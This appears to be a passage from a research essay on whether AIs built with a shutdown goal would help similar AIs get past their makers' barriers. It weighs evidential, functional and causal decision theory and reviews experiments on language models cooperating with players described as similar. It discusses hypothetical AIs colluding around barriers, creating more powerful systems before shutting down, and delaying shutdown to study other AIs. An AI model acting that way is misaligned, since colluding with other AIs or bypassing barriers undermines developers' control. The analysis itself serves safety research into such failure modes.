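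This kind of doubt may lead an AI to do worse things than help other AIs. Conitzer also warns that an AI might create additional powerful systems before it shuts down, to make sure the shutdown has worked. He recommends an extremely simple, fast and reliable shutdown button, and the table gives another reason for one. If the AI follows EDT and updates, a reliable switch and a credible promise not to restart it could remove its reason to help, however many copies of it there were. They would not be enough for an updateless AI. In the able-or-unable example, the switch always works, and the AI helps because of what it would have wanted if it had never reached the switch.

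## How closely the decisions of different AIs are linked

A self-interested AI that follows EDT helps only if Δ is above 1/3 in the two-AI example, or above 2/3 for an able AI whose own attempt fails one time in ten. Researchers have measured how often language models give the same answers, but the rate of agreement is an unreliable guide to Δ, and so to whether real AIs would pass these thresholds.

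In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* ("ECL" is evidential cooperation in large worlds), Finnveden supposes that another agent takes the action analogous to ours with some probability c, and otherwise behaves independently of us. If B helps with probability q when it is behaving independently, then h1 = c + (1 − c) × q and h0 = (1 − c) × q, so Δ = c whatever q is. A can therefore think of Δ as the probability that B's decision is, for practical purposes, the same decision as its own.

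### Copies that are not quite in the same position

If A and B run the same deterministic software on the same inputs, they must make the same choice, so Δ is 1. Real copies usually differ from this ideal because their outputs are partly random and they receive different inputs.

A language model normally writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can end differently. Suppose that this gives A and B the same probability p of helping, with separate random draws. If A knew p, its own choice would tell it nothing about B, just as one toss of a coin tells you nothing about the next if you already know the coin's bias. But if A is unsure of p, its choice is evidence about p. Let m be the average of A's estimates of p. The chance that both AIs help is the average of p², so h1 is that average divided by m. The chance that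 only B helps is the average of p × (1 − p), so h0 is that average divided by 1 − m. Subtracting one from the other gives

Δ = (average of p² − m²) / (m × (1 − m)).

If A considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, Δ is 1/3, and A neither gains nor loses by helping. If A thinks p is either 0.05 or 0.95, with equal probability, Δ is 0.81. If the two possibilities are 0.4 and 0.6, Δ is only 0.04. So randomness barely weakens the link between copies that almost always reach the same decision, as long as A does not yet know which decision that is. Randomness matters even less under FDT if A can treat p itself as the output of the shared procedure. A's chance of shutdown is then 0.5 + 0.2 × p, which is highest when p is 1.

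The link between two AIs' decisions is harder to assess when the AIs receive different inputs. Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that such links are fragile because they require the two agents to have compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs, and compatible evidence. He thinks a person might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who told her about it, so her choice might not be linked even to the one she would have made on another day. An AI with fixed software has no moods of this kind, but a long history of different prompts and tasks could have a similar effect.

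Buhler wrote the piece in 2023 and warns that it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views. For simplicity, he treats links as all or nothing. This may make the links look more fragile than they are, because a small difference between two AIs could lower Δ from 1 to 0.8 rather than to 0.

The AIs must also have comparable options. In Finnveden's model, c is zero for any agent that has no action analogous to ours. If A can help by publishing a way past a barrier and B can help only by sending its makers a message, it isn't obvious that A's choice is evidence about B's. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred's answers to common objections, gives an example in which one agent can pay $1 to give us $10, while we can transfer any amount to it. We don't know how large a transfer from us would correspond to its paying the $1.

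Nguyen and Aldred reply that agents with very different options may still face the same abstract choice, such as whether to commit themselves to benefiting the agents they cooperate with. They admit that, according to some unpublished work, the problem is severe enough to make the whole idea irrelevant. The reply seems more promising for two copies of one model than for the distant civilizations they had in mind. A and B could both be considering the policy "help similar AIs when I lose little by it," even though they would carry it out differently. But A would then need to estimate both how likely B is to adopt the policy and how much B's version of it would benefit A.

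### How alike different models are

Two models from the same developer often share training data and design, though they are not copies. Models from different developers may share less, although many learn from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how much difference this makes by examining the mistakes models make on multiple-choice questions. It uses mistakes because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right.

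The data came from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the larger leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the smaller one, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

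Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one, after allowing for the models' accuracy. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the larger leaderboard, the only one with data on architecture. Two related models from Meta, one of which could also process images, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was almost 99.9% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between those two.

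More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. If this pattern has continued, today's models may be more alike than the ones in the study. Consistent with this, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models were still far from identical, since at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions.

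Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, which is closer to making a decision than answering an exam question is. They measured how far each model's ratings departed from people's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these departures was about 0.65.

Unlike an exam question, the question of whether to help other AIs may have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests that allow many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time." They gave each model 100 such requests and collected 50 responses to each. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar these lists were, with 1 as the highest similarity. For responses from a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of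 cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote identical mottos when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth. Such overlaps sometimes persisted when a request was reworded, which suggests that two AIs can behave alike even if their prompts differ slightly.

These similarity scores are hard to interpret. Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, and any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a product description. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the reported similarity to responses answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found some similarity beyond that, but they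 also found that prompting reliably made the responses more diverse, and they leave open whether the effect is real. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

### Why agreement is not Δ

Suppose researchers watch A and B face the same choice a thousand times and neither ever helps. Although the two AIs always agree, the researchers can only estimate h0, the probability that B helps when A doesn't, which is close to 0. To calculate Δ they also need h1, the probability that B helps when A does, and they can't estimate it from this record because A never helped. Two exact copies that always refuse would produce the same record as two unrelated AIs that both happen to dislike helping.

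| How A and B behave | How often they choose alike | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ever helps | 100% | Unknown |
| Each helps 10% of the time, independently | 82% | 0 |
| Each helps half the time, and B matches A in 7 cases out of 10 | 70% | 0.4 |

If these frequencies are A's only evidence, A should help only in the last case, where A and B agree least often.

One could try to estimate Δ from the leaderboard figures by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer for a shared reason with probability c, and otherwise each choose a wrong answer at random. On the smaller leaderboard, c + (1 − c)/3 = 0.6, so c is 0.4. The same calculation for the larger one gives about 0.34. Both figures are just above the 1/3 that A needs.

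These figures don't establish that A should help a model from another company. Two models can agree simply because some wrong answers are tempting to almost any model. If A already knows that an answer is tempting, it learns little more about what B will say by giving that answer itself. The figures also cover only questions that both models got wrong, and answering those may not resemble deciding whether to help. A more relevant test would be to tell a model how similar the other player is and see whether its behavior changes, as some experiments have done.

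In a passage that Nguyen and Aldred quote, Ahmed points out that EDT depends on an agent's own conditional probabilities, not on statistical correlations in a population. Even if two AIs have a long record of choosing alike, Δ could still be zero for A because of what A knows when it decides.

### What an AI knows about its own motives

Eells's tickle defense relies on the same distinction. In the smoking lesion case, smoking and cancer are correlated across the population, but once someone has noticed her desire to smoke, smoking gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer.

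With the training quirk, Δ shrinks gradually as A becomes more certain whether it has the quirk. Suppose that AIs with the quirk help 80% of the time and those without it 20% of the time. A and B both have it or both lack it, and their choices are otherwise independent. If A thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, Δ is 0.36, just enough to give A a reason to help. If A examines its own inclinations and becomes 90% sure that it has the quirk, Δ falls to 0.17, which is no longer enough. If A becomes certain, Δ is zero.

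The defense is weaker when the AIs share their reasoning. A can notice its motives before it decides, but it can't know what its reasoning will conclude until it gets there. If B is working through the same argument, A needs that conclusion to predict B. Hofstadter's schoolchild may know which method of long division she uses, but she still has to finish dividing 507 by 13 before she knows what the other child will write. Similarly, A could know all of its goals and biases and still learn something about B from its own final choice.

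But A may be able to predict its own conclusion. If it has read records of a thousand earlier copies that considered the question and refused, it will expect both itself and B to refuse. Its final choice then gives it less new evidence about B, unless A thinks that if it departed from the pattern, B would too. A should think so if it would depart because of a new argument that B would also find persuasive, but not if it would depart because of a random error in its own reasoning.

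An AI can also break the link by thinking about it. Suppose A and B have behaved alike in every test, but then only A starts to consider what its choice indicates about B. A's decision now depends on an argument that B has not encountered, so their similar behavior in the past is a poor guide to whether they will decide alike in this case. A has a reason to help only if B is reasoning in roughly the same way, including about similar agents.

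### Estimates that nobody can check

Even if A and B can read each other's code, they can't both predict the other by running its code to the end, because A would have to simulate B simulating A, and so on. At least one of them must decide while uncertain about the other. A can look for clues, such as whether the same training process produced both programs, and use them to estimate h1 and h0. But A can test at most one of these estimates. If A doesn't help, it may find out what B does in that case, but not what B would have done if A had helped.

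Links may therefore be subjective in a way that ordinary facts are not. If A wrongly believes that B often helps unhelpful AIs, experience will correct it. But if A wrongly believes that B would not match its help, A will refuse, B may refuse as well, and A will have seen no evidence of its mistake. Two AIs could agree on everything they can check and still estimate the same link quite differently, without either being proved wrong. It isn't clear what would make one of them right, since the question involves the same kind of impossible supposition that causes problems for FDT.

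Talking might not solve the problem. If A sends the message "If you help, I will help," B learns that A's program produces that message, but B still has to judge what A would do if B helped and what A would do if B didn't. Occasionally helping at random would provide some evidence about the untested case. This could plausibly work for AIs that meet repeatedly, but an AI that succeeds in shutting itself down can't use what it learned in a later round.

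The problem is much less serious for near-copies. They probably use the same habits of thought to estimate the link, and experience gives plenty of support to the belief that "a near-copy of me will do what I do". AIs from different developers could have more trouble. Similar training might lead them to similar estimates, but AIs are under more pressure to predict what actually happens than to judge correctly what would have happened otherwise.

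In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden separates two kinds of uncertainty about how decisions are linked. Alice may lack information about which algorithm Bob uses. Or she may know all about both algorithms and still be philosophically confused about what probabilities to assign, a problem that standard theories of evidence don't help much with.

When the uncertainty is of the ordinary kind, an AI that follows EDT has a reason to investigate. In one of Finnveden's examples, two people can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a cheap test will reveal whether the link between them is 0.5 or 0.1. As in the two-AI problem, the recipient gains three times what the helper gives up. Suppose A and B are in this position and consider both values equally likely. The average link is 0.3, so helping without the test would lower A's chance of shutdown by 0.01. If both take the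 test and help only when the link is 0.5, A's chance rises by 0.025 on average, minus whatever A loses by taking the test. This is a problem for the failsafe, because an AI that is unsure whether to help may first spend time studying other AIs when its makers want it to shut down at once.

Finnveden also shows that links can run in only one direction. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice is evidence about Bob's, with a link of 0.5, but not about Carol's. Similarly, Bob thinks his choice is evidence only about Carol's, and Carol thinks hers is evidence only about Alice's. Alice should send money to Carol, who sees a link with her, because this suggests that Bob will send money to the person who sees a link with him, which is Alice. She pays $1 and expects $1.50 more from Bob. Sending money to Bob would suggest only that Bob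 will send money to Carol.

AIs of unequal ability could easily end up with such beliefs. A highly capable AI might be able to predict what a weaker one will do, and its own choice would then give it no evidence about the weaker AI's. The weaker AI, knowing little about the stronger one, might still treat its own choice as evidence about what the stronger one will do. With only two AIs, this gives neither a reason to help, since the stronger one gains nothing by helping and the weaker one can work that out. The links have to lead back to the helper, as they do in Oesterheld's donation circle.

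### Links with AIs that have the same goal

Most writing on these links concerns people who want to improve the world and are considering a compromise with distant agents who have other values. The compromise makes sense only if the two sides' decisions are linked. In a Substack post, *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) is skeptical that the idea of such a compromise should change what people or early AIs do, and thinks the same probably holds for advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions are plausibly linked much more closely to those of agents who share their values than to those of agents who don't.

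Buhler reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument and says that DiGiovanni has made the case better. He compares linked decisions to resemblances between animals. Two species that look and behave alike usually inherited their shared features from a common ancestor rather than evolving them separately. Similarly, two minds whose decisions are linked probably have a common origin, which will have shaped their values too. If a person's choices are linked mainly to those of people who want the same things she does, cooperating with them means doing what she would have done anyway.

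Finnveden replies to this in *Implications of ECL* that the argument for cooperating is nearly the same whatever one's values are, so if it persuades someone with one set of values, that is some evidence that it will persuade people with another. But he adds that a person's choice may be evidence mainly about people who are especially like her, perhaps in their values too. He guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. In the post that defines c, he uses a third as a rough figure for civilizations and calls himself "pretty clueless" about it.

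Nguyen and Aldred add that weak links can matter if there are enough of them. They use an example from Oesterheld. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, if there is a small chance of a link with each of very many agents, some of the links are probably real. Again, this is useful to A only if one act can help many AIs at once.

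DiGiovanni's objection has much less force against Conitzer's argument, because the AI is selfish. Two altruists who share the goal of reducing suffering want the same outcome, so neither gains anything extra by cooperating with the other. But when A and B have the goal of being shut down, each wants its own shutdown. Their goals are of the same kind but their interests are separate, which makes helping a prisoner's dilemma. If A's decisions are linked only to those of AIs with the same kind of goal, those AIs are also the ones that would most value A's help and might be deciding whether to give A the same help.

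AIs with a common origin also tend to be linked in the way A needs. A developer that gives the shutdown goal to one AI will probably give it to thousands of instances of the same model, with similar barriers and similar reasons to think about one another. Buhler's point about fragility still applies, since their prompts, tasks and experience will differ. But they need to match only well enough for Δ to exceed 1/3, and copies that work through the same argument could match that well even if they differ in many other ways.

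## How language models treat players described as similar to them

Researchers can test whether an AI would help another because the two decide alike by telling a model how similar another player is and observing its choice. In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues published the first experiments that varied the stated degree of similarity. They had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2, so under EDT a player should cooperate if the link between the two players' choices is stronger than 1/2.

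Kundu and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points. They also told it that the other agent had the same information and that this agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and the model answered with a probability for each move. They collected ten answers at each value of X, which is enough to show large differences but not small ones. In an earlier version of the prompt, they told the model only that it was X% similar to its opponent, and the models interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways. In the final version, they explained that the percentage measured how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem.

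When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, defected essentially every time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning turned on. People cooperate about 37% of the time in such experiments, according to the studies cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

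Affonso's own tests produced much more cooperation, up to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but they included repeated games, where cooperating can benefit a player through ordinary reciprocity. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of ten and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, so it would be hard to tell whether a model like that cooperated because of similarity or out of habit. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested are easier to interpret because nearly all of them started from zero cooperation.

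### What the models did as similarity rose

Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. All six reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

Of the other three models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level, and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero at higher levels.

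Claude Haiku's written reasoning suggests why a model might cooperate with a near-copy but not with a copy. In one answer at 80%, it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. In an answer at 100%, it reasoned that defecting was the dominant choice, that a player who reasoned identically would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. GPT 5.4 mini argued the same way. Both models accepted that the two players would choose alike and took this as a reason to expect defection, as a CDT agent does when it faces its copy in the two-AI example.

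Other models treated the percentage as a probability. At 40% similarity, Qwen assumed the other player would copy it with probability 0.4 and otherwise defect. Cooperating was then worth 0.8 points and defecting 1, so Qwen defected. On this reading, the percentage equals Δ. But a few answers assumed that a player who doesn't match will do the opposite, and Claude Haiku's figures of 1.6 and 1.4 fit that assumption. Then 80% similarity means that h1 is 0.8 and h0 is 0.2, so Δ is only 0.6.

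How A interprets a similarity score could decide whether it helps B. Suppose someone tells A that B is 60% similar to it. If A takes this to mean that B copies A's choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise doesn't help, Δ is 0.6 and A gains 0.08 by helping. If A takes it to mean that B matches A's choice 60% of the time and does the opposite 40% of the time, Δ is 0.2 and A loses 0.04 by helping.

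### The reasons the models gave

Kundu and colleagues had another model check the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. All the models gave a lot of weight to their own payoff. As similarity rose, more of their answers used Hofstadter's superrational reasoning, up to 96%. The models rarely mentioned the players' combined payoff.

The prompt told the models to maximize their own points. Without that instruction, their answers might have mentioned the common good more often, but the instruction makes the models better stand-ins for an AI with a self-regarding goal. They mostly cooperated while playing for their own points, like the AI in Conitzer's scenario.

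A model's written reasoning may not be what causes its choice, but some of the models' behavior also fits an expected-value calculation. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation and left its cost unchanged, several models began cooperating at lower levels of similarity, as the calculation recommends. When the researchers gave Gemini more room to reason, its gradual shift toward cooperation became a sharp switch at 50% similarity, exactly the threshold the calculation gives.

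Other results fit this explanation less well. Telling a model that another player is 30% different should have the same effect as telling it that the player is 70% similar. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini behaved much the same under both descriptions, but Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku defected throughout. If an AI's decision to help depends this much on wording, it will be difficult to predict from the AI's goal and decision theory alone.

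### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues also developed a formal model of this behavior, which they call a similarity equilibrium, for games that look the same from every player's position. Suppose all the players follow the same strategy and one of them considers switching to another. She assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the shared strategy. If no switch would raise her expected payoff, the shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium.

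When b is 0, a player expects to switch alone. The definition then matches that of a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. When b is 1, she expects everyone to switch with her, so a strategy is an equilibrium only if the players could not all do better by following a different one.

Suppose that neither AI in the two-AI example is helping, so each has a 0.5 chance of shutdown. A considers helping and assumes that B will join it with probability b. As in the evidential calculation, A's chance would then be 0.4 + 0.3 × b, which is more than 0.5 if b is above 1/3. Now suppose that both are helping, so each has a 0.7 chance. If A considers stopping and assumes that B will stop too with probability b, its chance would be

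0.5 × b + 0.8 × (1 − b) = 0.8 − 0.3 × b,

which is more than 0.7 if b is below 1/3. So when b is below 1/3, the only equilibrium is for neither AI to help, and when b is above 1/3, the only one is for both to help.

This is the same threshold as under EDT because b equals Δ from either starting point. If neither AI is helping, B helps with probability b if A starts helping and 0 if A doesn't. If both are helping, B helps with probability 1 if A continues and 1 − b if A stops.

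Symmetric games with two players and two options always have at least one similarity equilibrium, but some games with three or more options have none when b is between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how models behave and don't try to settle whether that behavior is rational. They acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who sees similarity as mere correlation would defect whatever the value of b.

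*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier model in which a causal decision theorist could have a reason to cooperate. Each player submits a program, and the programs respond to a score that measures how much they differ. Choosing a different program changes the score, and so may change what the other program does. The language models could not influence the other player in this way, because the experimenters set the score.

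| Game | Predicted threshold | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prisoner's dilemma | 1/2 | Six of nine reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Same cost, 5 points each if both cooperate | 1/5 | Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always from 10–30% on |
| Same cost, 10 points each if both cooperate | 1/10 | Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always from 10–30% on |
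| Public goods game with three players | 1/2 | Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% on; DeepSeek and Gemma never did so more than 42% of the time |
| The two-AI example | 1/3 | Not tested |

Judging by the second and third rows, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma would probably start helping at a similarity not far from 1/3 in the two-AI example. This is less certain because all the payoffs in that example are below 1. Kundu and colleagues found that multiplying the standard payoffs by 3 or 10 made little difference, but they didn't test smaller payoffs. *More at Stake* (2026), a study of five models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, found that the size of the payoffs does matter. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt gave them a selfish persona than a cooperative one. To learn how a model would treat chances of shutdown, a developer would have to use them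 as the payoffs in a test.

### More players, less cooperation

In the public goods game, each of three players could keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among all three. Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity, and Claude Haiku never contributed.

Kundu and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. If each of the other two players has a 50% chance of matching a contribution, there is only a 25% chance that both will. But a contributor needs only one match to break even, because she gets back half of the unit she contributes and each matching player gives her another half. At 50% similarity she can expect one match on average, so the similarity equilibrium gives a threshold of 1/2, the same as in the two-player game.

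The models that cooperated less with three players therefore failed to follow the reasoning that seemed to guide them with two. In theory, an AI has the strongest reason to help when one act benefits many similar AIs at once. If today's models are a guide, AIs may be less responsive to the argument for helping in those cases. However, this evidence comes from only one three-player game, and Gemini handled it well.

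The remaining games were the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers can undercut each other's price, and two coordination games, stag hunt and chicken. In the traveler's dilemma, Gemini again cooperated at high similarity. DeepSeek mostly did too, except at 100% similarity, where it usually undercut the other seller. Gemma kept its price high only at 100% similarity, and did so about 60% of the time. The coordination games provide less evidence about A and B, because a player doesn't always do better by refusing to cooperate.

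### Scores drawn from coin tosses

Kundu and colleagues also told five of the models where the similarity score supposedly came from. The sources included tests of moral judgment, personality, expert knowledge and views on decision theory. In two control conditions, an outside process had tossed a coin or rolled a die many times for each player, and the score was the share of results that matched, so it contained no information about how either player would decide.

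Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated more as these random scores rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the scores as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected regardless of the score's source. People make similar mistakes. In a 2004 experiment that Kundu and colleagues cite, people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

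The relevance of the other tests also had little effect on the models' choices, although the prompt instructed them to think hard about it. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that someone had computed a similarity score and that it was unavailable. Some models seem to respond partly to the word "similar" itself, rather than to evidence about the other player.

Kundu and colleagues then had each model estimate its similarity to another model after seeing the other's answers and explanations, but not its own answers. The models gave high scores even on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which their answers often differed. They averaged 1.62 points when they played with these estimates, but 1.02 when they played with scores based on how often their answers to this test agreed, barely more than the 1 point each gets if both defect. Tewolde concludes in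 *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that this kind of cooperation can be "poorly grounded" and that models tend to overestimate their similarity to others.

Overestimating similarity can benefit the AIs. If A and B both wrongly believe that their decisions are closely linked, both help, and each has a 0.7 chance of shutdown instead of 0.5. A does worse only if B is more like GPT 5.4 mini and refuses, which leaves A with a 0.4 chance. But the AIs' makers could not rely on weak links between their decisions to prevent them from helping one another. Even if B were an unrelated model, A might help it because of a superficial resemblance.

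### Shared reasoning or shared identity

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play repeated public goods games. They told some models that their opponent was another AI agent and others that it was their own model, identified by name. This changed how much the models contributed. The models may have favored players they regarded as themselves, or they may have expected a player with the same name to reason as they did.

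*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) separates these explanations using more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The researchers varied whether the other player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. When the other player's choices were linked to theirs, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. Za and colleagues conclude that the apparent effect of self-recognition comes from the expected link between the players' choices.

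This supports Conitzer's version of the argument over the one a reviewer raised with Goldstein and Robinson, in which an AI comes to believe it is identical with all its copies. That belief would give it no reason to help strangers. If Za and colleagues are right, giving each AI a strong sense of being a separate individual might do little to stop it from helping others, because it could still help any AI it expected to reason as it did.

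Za and colleagues also found that telling models to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions. We might expect this if the models differ on what rationality requires, as philosophers do, though other explanations are possible. After testing a model in five to ten situations, the researchers could partly predict how it would act in new ones, accounting on average for about half of the variation in behavior.

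### Similarity inferred from past behavior

An AI behind a barrier may have nobody to give it a similarity score, so it would have to judge for itself which other AIs think as it does. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) measured how similar models' internal representations were. Across 276 pairs of models in eight games, more similar pairs cooperated significantly more. This doesn't show that the models reasoned about their similarity, since they may just have understood each other better.

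*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that infer similarity from past play. According to Kundu and colleagues, an agent in the experiments sees either the full record of its dealings with the other player or records of how both of them played against the same scripted characters. Meulemans and colleagues report that optimally planning agents consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, where standard game theory predicts that both players will defect.

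Cooperation between agents with a shared history could have other causes, such as reciprocity. The records of play against scripted characters are more useful here, because each agent learns how the other tends to decide but has no favor to return. Conitzer's AI might have this kind of information too. It could know how the other AIs behaved when they faced similar tasks and barriers, even if it has never dealt with them.

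Meulemans and colleagues explain the result with a theory that builds on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, in which agents predict their own behavior along with everyone else's. When the records suggest that two agents behave alike, an agent that considers cooperating predicts that the other will too.

The earlier paper also argues that an ideal reasoner would assume some similarity before seeing any records, because it favors simple explanations and a world where two agents run related programs takes less information to describe than one where their programs are unrelated. But the paper proves only that its agents end up doing what is best according to their own beliefs about how they resemble one another, and those beliefs may be wrong.

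### From points to shutdown

None of these experiments gave a model the goal of being shut down. A language model that maximizes points in a game is following a temporary instruction, and may reason differently about a goal it acquired in training. Kundu and colleagues also presented similarity as the twist in the game, which strongly hints that it should affect the answer. Conitzer's AI would have to think of the question on its own, when it could simply shut itself down.

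The games also leave out the feature that matters most once an AI is certain to succeed in shutting itself down, which is that it can no longer gain from another player's cooperation. Researchers could test this by telling a model that it already has the maximum number of points and asking whether it would give some up to help similar players who do not. In the original games, six of the nine models cooperated fully with a player they believed to be exactly like them. If they refused to help in the new version, they would be acting as EDT recommends once an agent has updated on its own success. If they still helped, they might be updateless, or they might be responding to similarity in the way some of them responded to the coin tosses.

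## Which decision theory language models favour, and whether training can set it

The prisoner's dilemma experiments show what models do when someone tells them that another player resembles them. Researchers have also asked models which choices they think are right, and in 2026 one group changed a model's answers by training it. Such training matters for the failsafe because an agent that follows CDT doesn't help in the two-AI example, however alike they are. If developers could train an AI to reason causally, and it kept doing so, they might be able to give it the shutdown goal without giving it a reason to help other AIs.

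### Capable models lean away from CDT

Most of the evidence comes from DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Oesterheld wrote most of them. Of the 537 questions, 407 have correct answers and test capability, for example by asking what CDT would recommend. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model would take one box or two. These have no agreed answers, so researchers record whether the model's choice matches EDT's recommendation, CDT's, both or neither.

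*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. A model with that score can identify what each theory recommends, so if it favours one, the reason is probably not confusion about the theories.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores were more likely to choose EDT's answers to the attitude questions. They considered whether all models might favour EDT equally, but weaker ones make more mistakes in applying it. To check, they looked at groups of questions about the same scenario. After they controlled for how well a model understood the scenario, its overall capability still helped predict whether it would choose EDT's answer.

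Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Giving a model more time to think raised both its capability score and its agreement with EDT. This is a worrying result for the failsafe because the AI Conitzer imagines is very capable and may have plenty of time to think.

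DTBench's creators later compared developers. For Anthropic's models, the correlation between capability score and preferring answers that conflict with CDT was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For OpenAI's models it was 0.55. Across all developers it was 0.8, or 0.78 without Anthropic's models. But Anthropic's flagship models have become more capable with each release, and the preference's correlation with release date was also 0.97. Anything else that Anthropic changed steadily over the same period could explain the trend equally well.

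Nobody has established what causes this trend. Better reasoning may lead models away from CDT, or newer models may have learned more from LessWrong, where many users favour FDT and related theories, or from text that LessWrong influenced. Models from other companies could then have picked up the same views by training on Claude's output. If better reasoning explains the trend, we should expect a still more capable AI to reject CDT too. But if models learned the preference from text, a developer could probably change it by changing the training data.

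Decision theory does not seem to be a routine part of Anthropic's safety testing. Neither the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) nor the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists a decision theory evaluation in its table of contents.

### EDT or FDT?

DTBench has no separate category for FDT, and FDT and EDT agree on most of its questions, so a model that follows FDT would look much like one that follows EDT. To tell them apart, Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times. No expert had labeled what FDT recommends on these questions, so these counts depend on the model's own understanding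 of the theory. Still, Anthropic thinks a trend toward FDT may describe its models better than a trend toward EDT.

Models also choose FDT when asked directly which decision theory is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each did so 100 times out of 100.

The difference between FDT and EDT matters most for an AI that is certain it can shut itself down. Updateless FDT still recommends that such an AI help an exact copy, while EDT, after updating, does not. So a trend toward FDT is worse for the failsafe than a trend toward EDT would be.

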